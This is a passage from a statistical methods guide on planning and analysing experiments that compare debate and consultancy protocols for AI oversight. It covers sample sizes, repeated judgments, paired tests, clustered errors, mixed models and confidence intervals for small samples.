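| High | 2 | 72 | 162 | 650 | 1,805 |
| High | 5 | 50 | 112 | 448 | 1,245 |
| High | 10 | 42 | 95 | 381 | 1,059 |
| Low (0.06) | 1 | 56 | 126 | 502 | 1,395 |
| Low | 2 | 45 | 102 | 408 | 1,134 |
| Low | 5 | 39 | 88 | 352 | 977 |
| Low | 10 | 37 | 83 | 333 | 924 |
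| Either | Unlimited | 35 | 78 | 314 | 872 |

Going from one judgment to five reduces the number of items needed by more than half with a noisy judge, but by less than a third with a consistent one. With a consistent judge, judgments beyond the fifth make almost no further difference. The low-noise rows do not apply to a team that lowers the temperature, because the item and transcript variances would then exceed 0.10.

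Real protocol effects can be small enough to require large samples. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replacing debate with a cooperative protocol raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3 points on average and lowered two stronger judges' accuracy by 3.7 and 2.8 points. A study designed to detect a 10-point effect would probably miss all three.

If the number of items is fixed, the same formula gives the *minimum detectable effect*, 2.80 × √(*V*/*n*), where *V* is the sum in square brackets. With 50 items and the noisy judge, this is 22 points for *K* = 1 and 15 points for *K* = 5. Even with unlimited judgments, it is still 12.5 points, so a team that wants to detect a 5-point effect needs more items or more transcripts per item.

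These figures assume that the items are unrelated. If several questions share a story, the team has to multiply *n* by the design effect. For samples in the tens, the team should also add about two items, because the *t*-test's critical value is slightly larger than the 1.96 in the formula.

### Choosing the cheapest number of judgments

A debate between two models takes several long replies, while a judgment takes one reading and perhaps a short answer. Let *c*<sub>t</sub> be the cost of a transcript and *c*<sub>j</sub> the cost of a judgment. With one transcript per item and protocol, a study costs 2*n*(*c*<sub>t</sub> + *Kc*<sub>j</sub>). Let *V*<sub>rest</sub> stand for *V*<sub>item</sub> + *V*<sub>transcript</sub>. Since *n* is proportional to *V*<sub>rest</sub> + *V*<sub>judge</sub>/*K*, the total cost is proportional to

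(*V*<sub>rest</sub> + *V*<sub>judge</sub>/*K*) × (*c*<sub>t</sub> + *Kc*<sub>j</sub>)

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that change with *K*. One is *V*<sub>rest</sub> × *c*<sub>j</sub> × *K*, which grows with *K*, and the other is *V*<sub>judge</sub> × *c*<sub>t</sub>/*K*, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at

*K* = √[(*V*<sub>judge</sub> × *c*<sub>t</sub>) / (*V*<sub>rest</sub> × *c*<sub>j</sub>)]

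In the illustrative case, if a transcript costs as much as ten judgments, the best *K* is √(0.214 × 10/0.10) ≈ 4.6, or about 5. Detecting a 10-point effect then costs the equivalent of about 3,400 judgments, compared with 5,400 at *K* = 1, 3,500 at *K* = 3 and 3,800 at *K* = 10. Any *K* from 3 to 8 keeps the cost within about 7% of the minimum, so the team does not need precise estimates to choose well. If writing an item also costs money, half of that cost belongs in *c*<sub>t</sub>, because two protocols share the item.

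Zhou and colleagues derived the same square-root formula for programming tests, with the cost of a new problem in place of the cost of a transcript. On their benchmark, repeated runs become worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a model answer, and five runs are optimal when it costs about 88 times as much. They also found that using a suboptimal number of runs widens confidence intervals only slightly. If a new problem cost ten times as much, or about 880 times the cost of an answer, five runs would give intervals only 1.3% wider than the optimal number would.

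Zhou and colleagues found that unlimited repeated runs would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. Wang found a larger benefit on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. Pairing, which means comparing two models question by question, reduces the difference needed for significance from 11 points to 8, and averaging repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues studied the score of one model at a time, where differences in difficulty between problems dominate, and used a fairly low temperature. Wang's paired comparisons largely cancel those differences, so the remaining noise is mostly randomness in the answers, which averaging reduces. Protocol comparisons are closer to Wang's case. But Wang averaged over fresh answers, and the equivalent in a debate experiment is a fresh transcript with a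 fresh judgment, which gives a larger gain than judging the same transcript again.

Varying the prompt or the judge may also be a better use of extra calls than exact repetition. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated variances for a safety test with 141 items and projected the standard error of other designs. Compared with a single call per item, three prompts and three judges with no repeats (nine calls per item) cut the projected standard error by 49%. Five prompts, three judges and eight repeats (120 calls per item) cut it by only another 5%. Messing was estimating an overall safety rate, and a strict or lenient judge adds error directly to that rate. In a protocol comparison, a judge's general strictness affects both protocols and partly cancels, so the gain from adding judges depends on whether they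 respond differently to debate.

### When a new transcript beats another judgment

Suppose the 0.10 in the illustrative case consists of an item variance of 0.04 and a transcript variance of 0.06. A team has enough money for 32 judgments, or the equivalent, per item and protocol. It could use that money in three ways:

| Use of the money | Variance |
|---|---|
| One transcript with 22 judgments | 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.214/22 = 0.110 |
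| Two transcripts of the same item, six judgments each | 0.04 + 0.06/2 + 0.214/12 = 0.088 |
| Two different items, one transcript and six judgments each | (0.04 + 0.06 + 0.214/6)/2 = 0.068 |

Adding new items is best whenever suitable ones cost little, because it reduces all three variances. When no more items are available, a second transcript per item is better than many judgments of the first. The best number of judgments per transcript is then √[(*V*<sub>judge</sub> × *c*<sub>t</sub>)/(*V*<sub>transcript</sub> × *c*<sub>j</sub>)], which is about 6 here. Item variance does not appear in this formula because the team can no longer reduce it. If a transcript costs little more than a judgment, as in a one-round consultancy with a small model, the best number falls to one or two.

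Consultancy has an extra source of transcript variance if the team assigns the consultant's side at random and runs one consultancy per item. The judge in the baseline example is right in 90% of consultancies for the correct answer and 20% of those for the wrong one, so random assignment adds ((0.90 − 0.20)/2)², or about 0.12, to the transcript variance. With *K* = 5, this raises the number of items needed to detect a 10-point difference from 112 to 208.

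Running each consultancy once for each side removes this variance. An alternative that needs fewer runs is to assign the consultant the correct answer on exactly half of the items, calculate the protocol effect separately for each half and average the two. The standard error must then be calculated from the variation within each half.

### One verdict per item

Many experiments record a single verdict per item under each protocol. The usual analysis is then McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant items, the ones that the judge gets right under one protocol and wrong under the other. If *ψ* (psi) is the share of items that are discordant, the number of shared items for 80% power is

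*n* = [1.96 × √*ψ* + 0.84 × √(*ψ* − *δ*²)]² / *δ*²

The quantity *ψ* − *δ*² is the variance of a single item's difference, and it equals the sum in square brackets in the variance formula when *T* and *K* are both 1. For the illustrative case with *K* = 1, *ψ* is 0.324 and the McNemar formula gives 252 items instead of 246. The answers differ slightly because McNemar's test calculates its standard error as if there were no effect.

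If each protocol has its own items, the number per protocol is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / *δ*²

Suppose the judge is right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy. If each protocol uses separate items, the team needs 7.85 × (0.1344 + 0.1924)/0.01, or about 257 items per protocol and 514 in all. If both protocols use the same items, and the judge is right under only one protocol on 20% of them, the team needs [1.96 × 0.447 + 0.84 × 0.436]²/0.01, or about 155 items.

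The saving depends on the discordant share. If it is 12%, with eleven items judged correctly only under debate for every one judged correctly only under the other protocol, 92 shared items are enough. If success under one protocol is independent of success under the other, the share is 0.84 × 0.26 + 0.16 × 0.74, or 34%, and the team needs 262 shared items. It then writes about half as many items as it would with separate sets, but makes just as many transcripts and judgments. A planner without pilot data can use 34% as a cautious guess.

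Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) brought this kind of calculation to language-model research in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. In their example, two models agree on 90% of items and one is 2 percentage points more accurate, so the better model alone is right on 6% of items and the other alone on 4%. A test with 500 items has about 25% power to detect this difference, and one with 2,000 has nearly 80%. The McNemar formula gives 1,960 items for 80% power in the same case. They estimated agreement from past results on each benchmark, and judged three benchmarks then in common use too small to detect the improvements researchers were reporting.

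### Simulating the study

The formulas assume a simple design. They do not cover a majority vote over five judgments, several questions per story or transcripts that fail more often under one protocol. For such cases, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The planner writes a program that generates imaginary data with a known effect, runs the planned test on each imaginary dataset, and counts how often the test finds the effect. A version for a debate experiment looks like this:

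```
choose n, T, K and the true effect
choose the spread of: item difficulty, item-by-protocol
    deviations, transcript deviations
set a baseline for each protocol so that average accuracy
    differs by the true effect

repeat 10,000 times:
    for each item:
        draw the item's difficulty
        for each protocol:
            draw an item-by-protocol deviation
            for each of T transcripts:
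                draw a transcript deviation
                u = logistic(baseline + difficulty + deviations)
                draw K verdicts, each correct with probability u
            score = share of correct verdicts
        difference = debate score - consultancy score
    estimate = average difference
    p = result of the planned test on the differences
    save estimate and p

power        = share of all runs with p < 0.05 and the right sign
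exaggeration = average size of the estimate in runs with p < 0.05,
               divided by the true effect
wrong sign   = share of the runs with p < 0.05 that have the wrong sign
```

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. To simulate shared stories, the planner draws one extra deviation per story and adds it to every item from that story. To simulate majority voting, the planner replaces each item's share of correct verdicts with 1 if most of them are correct and 0 otherwise. With 10,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points.

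The planner should run the program again with a true effect of zero. About 5% of these runs should be significant, and a much higher figure means the planned test is wrong for the design. This check matters most for small samples. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items to find methods that work at that size. Arawjo warns against bootstrap confidence intervals, which come from resampling the observed items and are often badly calibrated when there are few of them. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

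A simulation's accuracy depends on the spreads it assumes, so they should come from the pilot where possible. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) show how to fit generalized linear mixed models to benchmark results in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST. These models estimate each item's difficulty and the variance from each source on the same logistic scale that the program uses. A planner can fit one to the pilot data, copy the estimates into the program, and then repeat the simulation with less favourable values.

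### How small studies exaggerate effects

Underpowered studies, like the invented one with 50 items per protocol, tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. Occasionally they also get the sign wrong, when an estimate far on the wrong side of zero reaches significance. Card and colleagues call the exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error and the reversal a Type S (sign) error. The next table shows both, calculated from the normal distribution, for a true effect of 5 points and the noisy judge from the illustrative case.

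| Items | *K* | Power | Average exaggeration if significant | Wrong sign if significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 9% | 3.8 times | 5% |
| 50 | 5 | 15% | 2.6 times | 1% |
| 112 | 5 | 29% | 1.8 times | 0.1% |
| 448 | 5 | 80% | 1.1 times | Almost never |

A team that expected a 10-point effect would choose the design with 112 items. If the true effect is only 5 points, the significant results will average about 9 points, and the team will conclude that its expectation was right. Another team that plans a replication around a 9-point effect will also make its study too small.

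Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, shows how misleading small samples can be. Lin tested ways of choosing which frames of a long video a model sees before it answers a question. On the first 200 questions, one method with added speech transcripts beat evenly spaced frames by 6.5 points, but on all 900 its lead was 1.7 points. Of four such comparisons, three showed larger differences on the first 200 questions than on all 900, and the fourth changed sign. Lin then drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions for a method that led by 1.2 points on the full set. The method came out behind in 35.8% of the subsets.

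Most of those reversed results would not have been significant, so they are not Type S errors, but they would still mislead anyone who reads only the direction of a result. The minimum detectable effect with 200 questions was between 8.3 and 10.4 points. According to Lin, papers in this field report gains of 1 to 5 points using a few hundred questions.

Small estimates from small studies can also mislead. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared how sensitive two versions of a judging procedure are to prompt wording. An earlier version of the work, with three judges from one company, reported no effect on factuality judgments. With 24 judges, only four of the estimates for that task were within the range the researchers considered negligible. They also count an estimate as underpowered if it is smaller than the minimum detectable effect, and about half the estimates on three of their four tasks are.

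That way of counting only restates the p-values, because an estimate smaller than 2.80 standard errors is one with a p-value above 0.005. Card and colleagues warn against calculating power from a study's own result for this reason. It is more useful to compare the minimum detectable effect with the smallest effect of interest, which the team chose before it saw the data.

### Planning with human judges

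Human judgments are usually the most expensive part of the study. If a model-written transcript costs $1 and paying a person to read and judge it costs $10, the cost formula with the illustrative variances gives √(0.214 × 0.1/0.10), or about 0.5, so one judgment per transcript is best. If people also write the arguments, a transcript may cost as much as four judgments, and the formula gives about three judgments per transcript.

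A second judgment also has to come from a second person, because the first person remembers their verdict. *V*<sub>judge</sub> then includes disagreement between people as well as each person's inconsistency. In protocols where the judge asks questions, a second person who only reads the transcript is doing a different task, so repeating the judgment requires a new conversation.

Research on human ratings mostly supports rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), studies with one rating on each of *n* documents ranked systems more stably than studies with two ratings on half as many. Card and colleagues looked at studies in which people scored generated text, most often with three ratings per item and at most 100 items, and found that this design could detect only differences of about a fifth of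 the scale. They advise collecting more ratings per item, but their simulations add ratings without removing items, which does not test how to divide a fixed number of ratings.

The best balance between items and ratings per item also depends on the measure. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, with a fixed budget of 2,500 ratings, more items help most when the measure counts which system wins on each item, while other measures can benefit from as many as 100 ratings per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that the best number of raters per item rises when the analysis tracks who gave each rating, from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in a dataset on toxic language. Debate experiments probably need far fewer judgments per item, because a debate judge has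 a correct answer to find, whereas people disagree about toxicity for lasting reasons. Debate experiments should still record who gave each judgment.

The number of judges can limit a study as much as the number of items. Suppose that judges' accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and a team assigns ten judges to debate and ten others to consultancy. The choice of judges alone gives the difference between the groups a standard error of √(2 × 0.08²/10), or 3.6 points, so the study cannot reliably detect an effect below 10 points however many items they judge. If every judge instead evaluates equal numbers of debates and consultancies, on different items, individual ability cancels out and only differences in how judges respond to debate remain.

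Fatigue and practice can bias the result as well as add noise. A judge who reads ten transcripts in an afternoon may skim the last few, or may have learned how debaters mislead. If the debates always come first, either change will look like a protocol effect. Randomising the order for each judge prevents this bias, and short sessions limit the loss of accuracy. Planners should use a pilot with real judges to set the number of judgments per session, and should budget for recruiting more judges, because a person expected to make forty careful judgments may make only fifteen.

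## Testing the difference between two protocols

Once a team has its verdicts, it must test whether chance could plausibly explain the difference between the protocols. The right test depends on whether both protocols used the same items, how many judgments each item received, and whether items share a story or a judge.

### A worked table of 100 items

Suppose a judge gives one verdict under each protocol on 100 unrelated items.

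| | Right after consultancy | Wrong after consultancy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after debate | 67 | 15 | 82 |
| Wrong after debate | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The protocol effect is 82 − 72 = 10 points. *McNemar's test* uses only the 20 discordant items, because the other 80 had the same result under both protocols. If the protocols were equally good, each discordant item would be equally likely to favour either protocol, like a coin toss. The probability of 5 or fewer heads in 20 tosses is 21,700/1,048,576, or 2.1%. Doubling this to allow for a difference in the other direction gives p = 0.041.

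An unpaired test of the same two accuracies treats them as results from separate sets of 100 items. Its standard error is √(2 × 0.77 × 0.23/100), or 6.0 points, where 0.77 is the average accuracy, and p is 0.09. The unpaired test has to allow for the possibility that debate happened to draw easier items. That could not have happened here, because both protocols used the same ones. The paired variance of a single item's difference is

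0.148 + 0.202 − 2 × 0.080 = 0.190

The first two numbers are the variances of the verdicts under each protocol, *p*(1 − *p*). The 0.080 is their covariance, which is the share of items judged correctly under both protocols minus the share expected if the results were unrelated (0.67 − 0.82 × 0.72). Pairing therefore reduces the standard error to √(0.190/100), or 4.4 points.

The gain from pairing comes entirely from the covariance between the judge's results under the two protocols. Suppose the accuracies were still 82% and 72%, but the results were unrelated. The judge would then be right under both protocols on about 59 items, only after debate on 23, only after consultancy on 13, and under neither on 5. The standard error would be 5.9 points, almost the same as in the unpaired test, and the exact McNemar test would give p = 0.13.

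Pairing is likely to add little precision when debate is compared with direct answering on a hidden text. A judge who is guessing gets a random half of the items right, and this should be unrelated to which items make for good debates. Sampling the judge's verdicts also weakens the covariance, because some items become discordant by chance. Using the same items is still worthwhile in both cases, since it saves writing new ones and rarely makes the comparison less precise.

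### Choosing a version of McNemar's test

The coin-toss calculation above is the exact version of the test, and many textbooks recommend it for small samples. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against ever using it. They calculated the false positive rates of five versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's rate averaged 2.0%, below the 5% allowed, so it missed real effects more often than necessary.

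For routine use, they prefer the *mid-p* test, which subtracts the probability of the observed count from the exact p-value. The probability of exactly 5 heads in 20 tosses is 0.015, so the worked table's p-value falls from 0.041 to a mid-p of 0.027. Across the 9,595 scenarios, the mid-p test's false positive rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. To detect a 25-point difference with 80% power, it needed an average of 43 pairs, compared with 49 for the exact test.

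The asymptotic version replaces the coin-toss probabilities with a normal curve. It divides the difference between the discordant counts by the square root of their sum, which gives 10/√20 = 2.24 and p = 0.025 for the worked table. It was slightly more powerful than the mid-p test. Its false positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but the maximum was 5.4%, an excess too small to matter much.

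The choice matters more when p is near the threshold. In one medical example with 21 children, Fagerland and colleagues got p = 0.070 from the exact test and 0.039 from the mid-p test. A team should therefore state in its plan which test it will use, since the temptation to switch is strongest in such cases.

### Averaging repeated judgments before testing

McNemar's test needs one verdict per item and protocol. If the judge gave several, the team should first average them, so that each item has one score for debate and one for consultancy. A *sign-flip permutation test* then works as follows:

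1. Subtract each item's consultancy score from its debate score.
2. Average these differences to get the observed protocol effect.
3. For each item, toss a coin and reverse the sign of its difference if the coin lands heads. Average the differences again.
4. Repeat step 3 10,000 times.
5. Count the averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed effect, in either direction. Add 1 to this count and divide by 10,001 to get the p-value.

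If the choice of protocol made no difference, an item that scored 0.8 after debate and 0.4 after consultancy could just as easily have scored the other way round. The coin tosses generate results that would be equally likely under that assumption, and adding 1 counts the observed result as one of them.

With very few items, the team can list every pattern of signs. Suppose six items have differences of +0.6, +0.4, +0.4, +0.2, 0 and −0.2, for an average of +0.23. The zero has no sign to flip, so the other five differences give 2⁵ = 32 patterns. Six of them give an average at least as far from zero as +0.23, so p = 6/32, or 0.19. Even if all five differences had favoured debate, p would have been 2/32, or 0.06, so no result from five nonzero differences can reach significance with this test.

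The permutation test assumes that the differences would be symmetric around zero if there were no effect, but not that they are normally distributed. The symmetry assumption can fail if debate helps a lot on a few items and hurts slightly on many. This failure hardly matters in large samples, because flipping the signs at random still produces about the right amount of variation. With one verdict per item, the test is identical to the exact McNemar test, so it has the same low power.

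The simplest confidence interval is the average difference plus or minus *t* × *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the item differences and *t* is about 2.01 for 50 items. If *s* is 0.38, the interval extends 10.8 points either way. For numerical scores, Arawjo instead recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size. In those simulations, all three tests (permutation, Wilcoxon and paired *t*) had false positive rates of 4.8% or 4.9% on continuous scores and nearly equal power. The permutation and *t*-tests have the advantage of testing the average difference, which is the protocol effect.

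### Items that share a story or a judge

If several questions come from one story, their differences may be related, and a test that treats them as separate will overstate the evidence. *Cluster-robust standard errors* correct for this. The team subtracts the overall average from each item's difference, adds up the results within each story, squares these totals and sums them:

SE = (1/*n*) × √[Σ<sub>stories</sub> (Σ<sub>items in story</sub> (*d*<sub>*i*</sub> − *d̄*))²]

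Suppose four stories have three questions each, and the differences between the protocols are (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). The average difference is 2/12, or 17 percentage points. If we subtract this average from each difference and add up the results within each story, the totals are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and their squares sum to 5. The clustered standard error is therefore √5/12, or 18.6 points, compared with 16.0 if the team ignores which questions share a story.

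This method allows any kind of dependence within a story, but it assumes that different stories are unrelated and that there are many of them, and four is far too few. Multiplying the standard error by √(4/3) and using the *t* value for four observations, 3.18, widens the interval from ±37 to ±68 points. If every story has the same number of questions, this is the same as a *t*-test on the four story averages, which is often the easiest analysis to do. In a permutation test, the team should flip all the signs in a story together, and p can then fall below 0.05 only if there are at least six stories.

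Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how badly clustered methods fail with few clusters. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template has many variants with different names and numbers. With 100 problems from 10 templates, a 95% interval that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. A cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole templates, raised this to 85%, and to 93% with 20 templates.

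The other test drew 40 programming tasks from a few of the repositories in SWE-bench Verified. The cluster bootstrap's coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four and 53% with two. With one repository, its coverage was 0% because a single repository provides nothing to resample, while ignoring the clustering gave 83% coverage.

More careful corrections include CR2, which adjusts for small-sample bias, and the wild cluster bootstrap, which randomly flips whole clusters much as the permutation test does. But Qiu points out that they still rely on the clusters in the sample. Qiu instead estimates the correlation *ρ* within clusters from earlier data and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% in the samples concentrated on few templates or repositories. Qiu tested this on the scores of single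 models, so a team comparing protocols would need an estimate of *ρ* for the item differences.

Judges are clusters too if each one evaluates several transcripts. When each judge sees several items and several judges see each item, the team can add the variance clustered by item to the variance clustered by judge, then subtract the variance clustered by item-and-judge pair, which the sum counts twice. This method requires many items and many judges.

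### Mixed models for items and judges

A *logistic mixed model* handles items and judges together, and copes well with designs where each judge sees a different selection of items. It models the logarithm of the odds that a verdict is correct:

log[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub> × debate + (*a*<sub>item</sub> + *b*<sub>item</sub> × debate) + (*c*<sub>judge</sub> + *d*<sub>judge</sub> × debate)

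Here "debate" is 1 for debate and 0 for consultancy. *β*<sub>1</sub> is the effect of debate for a typical item and judge. The *random intercepts*, *a* and *c*, let some items be easier and some judges be better. The *random slopes*, *b* and *d*, let the effect of debate vary across items and judges. The effects are *crossed* because each judge sees many items and each item is seen by many judges. In the R package lme4, the model is `correct ~ protocol + (1 + protocol | item) + (1 + protocol | judge)`. If a judge reads the same transcript more than once, the model also needs a random intercept for the transcript.

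*TRIAGE* (2024), a test of medical ethics in simulated mass casualties, used a similar statistical model to compare language models, each of which answered every question nine times. The statistical model included a random slope for each language model on each question, which allowed one language model to be better on some questions and worse on others. It also treated the kind of syntax as a random effect, although three kinds are too few to estimate a variance well.

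Leaving out the random slopes can make the standard error too small. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) ran prompts repeatedly with and without web search, among other conditions, and included only a random intercept for each prompt. In that model, search changes the log odds by the same amount on every prompt. In the earlier example where debate helps on half of all items and hurts on the rest, the item variance is 0.04, so with 50 items the standard error of the average effect cannot fall below √(0.04/50), or 2.8 points. Without random slopes for items, the estimated standard error would keep shrinking as the judge gave more verdicts on the same items.

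The same problem may explain a result in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compared human and AI reviews of scientific papers. When the analysis averaged the comments on each paper, the difference in correctness between GPT-5.2 and the top-rated human reviewer had a p-value of 0.046. A mixed model with a random intercept for each paper gave p < 0.001. The study attributes the smaller p-value to greater statistical power. However, 0.046 is the safer figure because the mixed model had no random slopes to let the difference vary between papers, and its fitting method, variational Bayes, often understates uncertainty.

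Mixed models also assume that the random effects are normally distributed on the log-odds scale. With few judges, the software may estimate the variance between judges as zero, which treats all judges as equally good. The fit may also fail to converge, as it did for Recchia and colleagues. A team with five model judges would do better to estimate the protocol effect separately for each judge and name the judges.

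*β*<sub>1</sub> is in log-odds, so its effect in percentage points depends on the starting accuracy. A value of 0.6 raises a 50% chance of being right to 65%, but a 90% chance only to 94%. To report the protocol effect in percentage points, the team has to calculate the predicted accuracy under each protocol for every item and judge, then average the differences.

### Intervals for fewer than 100 items

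The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are approximately normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such intervals on simulated data with between 3 and 100 questions. The 95% intervals for a single model's accuracy contained the true value 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval has no width.

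For a single accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a standard formula that avoids this problem. Arawjo also chose the Wilson interval for binary verdicts. The two papers disagree about which method to use for the difference between two sets of verdicts on the same items.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model for paired data. It treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand and assumes the two sets of results are probably positively correlated. The program draws 10,000 possible combinations of two accuracies and a correlation, and weights each by how well it predicts the observed 2 × 2 table. It then reports the range containing the middle 95% of the weighted differences in accuracy. In their simulations with small samples, the intervals from all the non-Bayesian methods contained the true value much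 less often than their stated level.

Their main simulations favour the Bayesian method, because they draw the true accuracies from the same distribution that the method assumes. Under those conditions, a Bayesian interval always has the right coverage on average. They also tried other distributions and fixed accuracies, and found that the Bayesian interval generally did at least as well as the normal one.

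Arawjo tested that method against others, including an interval by Bonett and Price that was not in the earlier comparison. The Bonett–Price interval adds 1 to each discordant count and 2 to the number of items, then applies the usual formula. For the worked table, the adjusted shares are 16/102 and 6/102, the estimate is 9.8 points, and the interval is

0.098 ± 1.96 × √[(0.157 + 0.059 − 0.098²)/102] = 0.010 to 0.186

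or 1.0 to 18.6 points. The next table gives the share of simulated 95% intervals that contained the true difference, with one verdict per item and condition.

| Interval | 15 items | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett–Price | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| Bayesian paired | 98.6% | 98.0% | 97.3% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 89.0% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 62.9% | 76.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 88.6% | 1.0% |
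| BCa bootstrap | 55.1% | 70.3% | 77.9% | 83.6% | 85.6% | 1.0% |

The bootstrap, which resamples the observed items, fails when few of them are discordant. If the discordant share is 10%, a sample of 15 items has a 21% chance of containing no discordant items. When that happens, every resample shows a difference of zero, and the interval has no width. The Bonett–Price interval is then ±16 points. The BCa bootstrap, which is meant to correct the percentile version, does even worse.

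Arawjo's simulated data deliberately included very lopsided cases, which make the bootstrap's coverage look worse than it usually is. On samples from real benchmark results, the percentile bootstrap's coverage was 83.0% with 15 items, 93.5% with 50 and 95.5% with 100. The warning also applies mainly to single right-or-wrong verdicts. On continuous scores, which are closer to averages of repeated judgments, simulated coverage was 94.2% with 50 items. The paired *t* interval's coverage was within 0.1 points of 95% at every sample size, so there is little reason to use a bootstrap for such scores either. Arawjo has not yet published a validation of intervals for repeated runs.

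The case for Bonett–Price over the Bayesian interval is modest. Bonett–Price had higher worst-case coverage and a lower false positive rate (1.2% against 2.3%), but both rates are well below 5%, and the Bayesian interval detected slightly more real differences (24.4% against 20.4%). Arawjo reports that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items. This is probably because fewer of the 10,000 random draws land near the right answer as the data become more informative. If so, more draws would help. Bonett–Price needs only a calculator, so it is the better default when each item has one verdict.

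The case for the Bayesian approach is stronger when items are clustered. Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions grouped by task and found that, in small samples, even clustered standard errors gave intervals with too little coverage. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage. They developed it to estimate a single model's accuracy, so comparing protocols would require extending it.

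### Counting repeated verdicts as independent

Suppose a judge gives five verdicts per protocol on each of 50 items and is right in 195 of 250 verdicts after debate (78%) and 175 of 250 after consultancy (70%). An unpaired test on the 500 verdicts has a standard error of √(2 × 0.74 × 0.26/250), or 3.9 points, and gives p = 0.04. If the 50 per-item differences in accuracy have a standard deviation of 0.38, their mean has a standard error of 0.38/√50, or 5.4 points, and a paired test gives p = 0.14. The unpaired test understates the standard error here because treating the five verdicts on each item as independent shrinks it by more than ignoring the shared items inflates it.

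### Comparing a significant gain with a non-significant one

A team measures the gains from debate and consultancy over direct answering, on separate sets of items. The gain from debate is 10 points with a standard error of 4.5 (p = 0.03), and the gain from consultancy is 6 points with the same standard error (p = 0.18). The difference between the gains is 4 points, with a standard error of √(4.5² + 4.5²), or 6.4 (p = 0.53). Although only the gain from debate is significant at the 0.05 level, the results do not show that debate works better than consultancy, and they are quite compatible with consultancy being better.

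The team should test the difference between the gains directly. If both protocols and direct answering used the same items, direct answering cancels out:

(debate − direct) − (consultancy − direct) = debate − consultancy

Carro and colleagues compared human judges' accuracy before and after each protocol and reported p = 0.028 for debate and p = 1.0 for consultancy. These two p-values alone don't show whether debate was better than consultancy.

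### Reading a non-significant result as no effect

Suppose the judge is right on 76 of 100 items after debate and 74 after consultancy, including 12 items it gets right only after debate and 10 only after consultancy. The difference is 2 points, with a standard error of √[(0.22 − 0.02²)/100], or 4.7 points, and a 95% interval from −7 to +11 points. The difference is far from significant, but the data are also consistent with a 10-point benefit from debate.

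An *equivalence test* can provide evidence that any effect is too small to matter. The team chooses a margin, normally the smallest effect of interest, and runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One tests against the possibility that debate is better by at least the margin, and the other against the possibility that it is worse by at least the margin. If both are significant, the team can conclude that the effect is smaller than the margin in either direction. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely within the margin.

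With an equivalence margin of 5 points, the study of 100 items does not show that the protocols are equivalent, because its 90% interval runs from −6 to +10. A study of 800 items, with 90 favouring debate and 86 favouring consultancy, would show equivalence. Its estimate would be 0.5 points with a standard error of 1.7, giving a 90% interval of −2.2 to +3.2. Evidence of equivalence therefore needs a large study, and a small study with an unclear result should be described as inconclusive.

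Researchers need to set the equivalence margin in the analysis plan, because a team that chooses it after seeing the results can always find one wide enough to pass the equivalence test. A result can also be both statistically significant and equivalent if the confidence interval excludes zero but stays inside the margin. Debate could then have a real benefit that is too small to justify the extra effort.

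### Testing many judges and tasks

Comparing two protocols with five judges on four tasks takes 20 tests. If no effect is real and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level is 64%. Different corrections for multiple testing can lead to different conclusions. For example, if five judges have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.030 and 0.20, one result is significant at the 0.05 level after a Bonferroni correction, two after Holm, and four after Benjamini-Hochberg, which controls the false discovery rate rather than the chance of any false positive.

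- The *Bonferroni* correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. The threshold is 0.01, and only one judge passes.
- The *Holm* correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Two judges pass, since 0.012 is below 0.0125 but 0.021 is above 0.0167.
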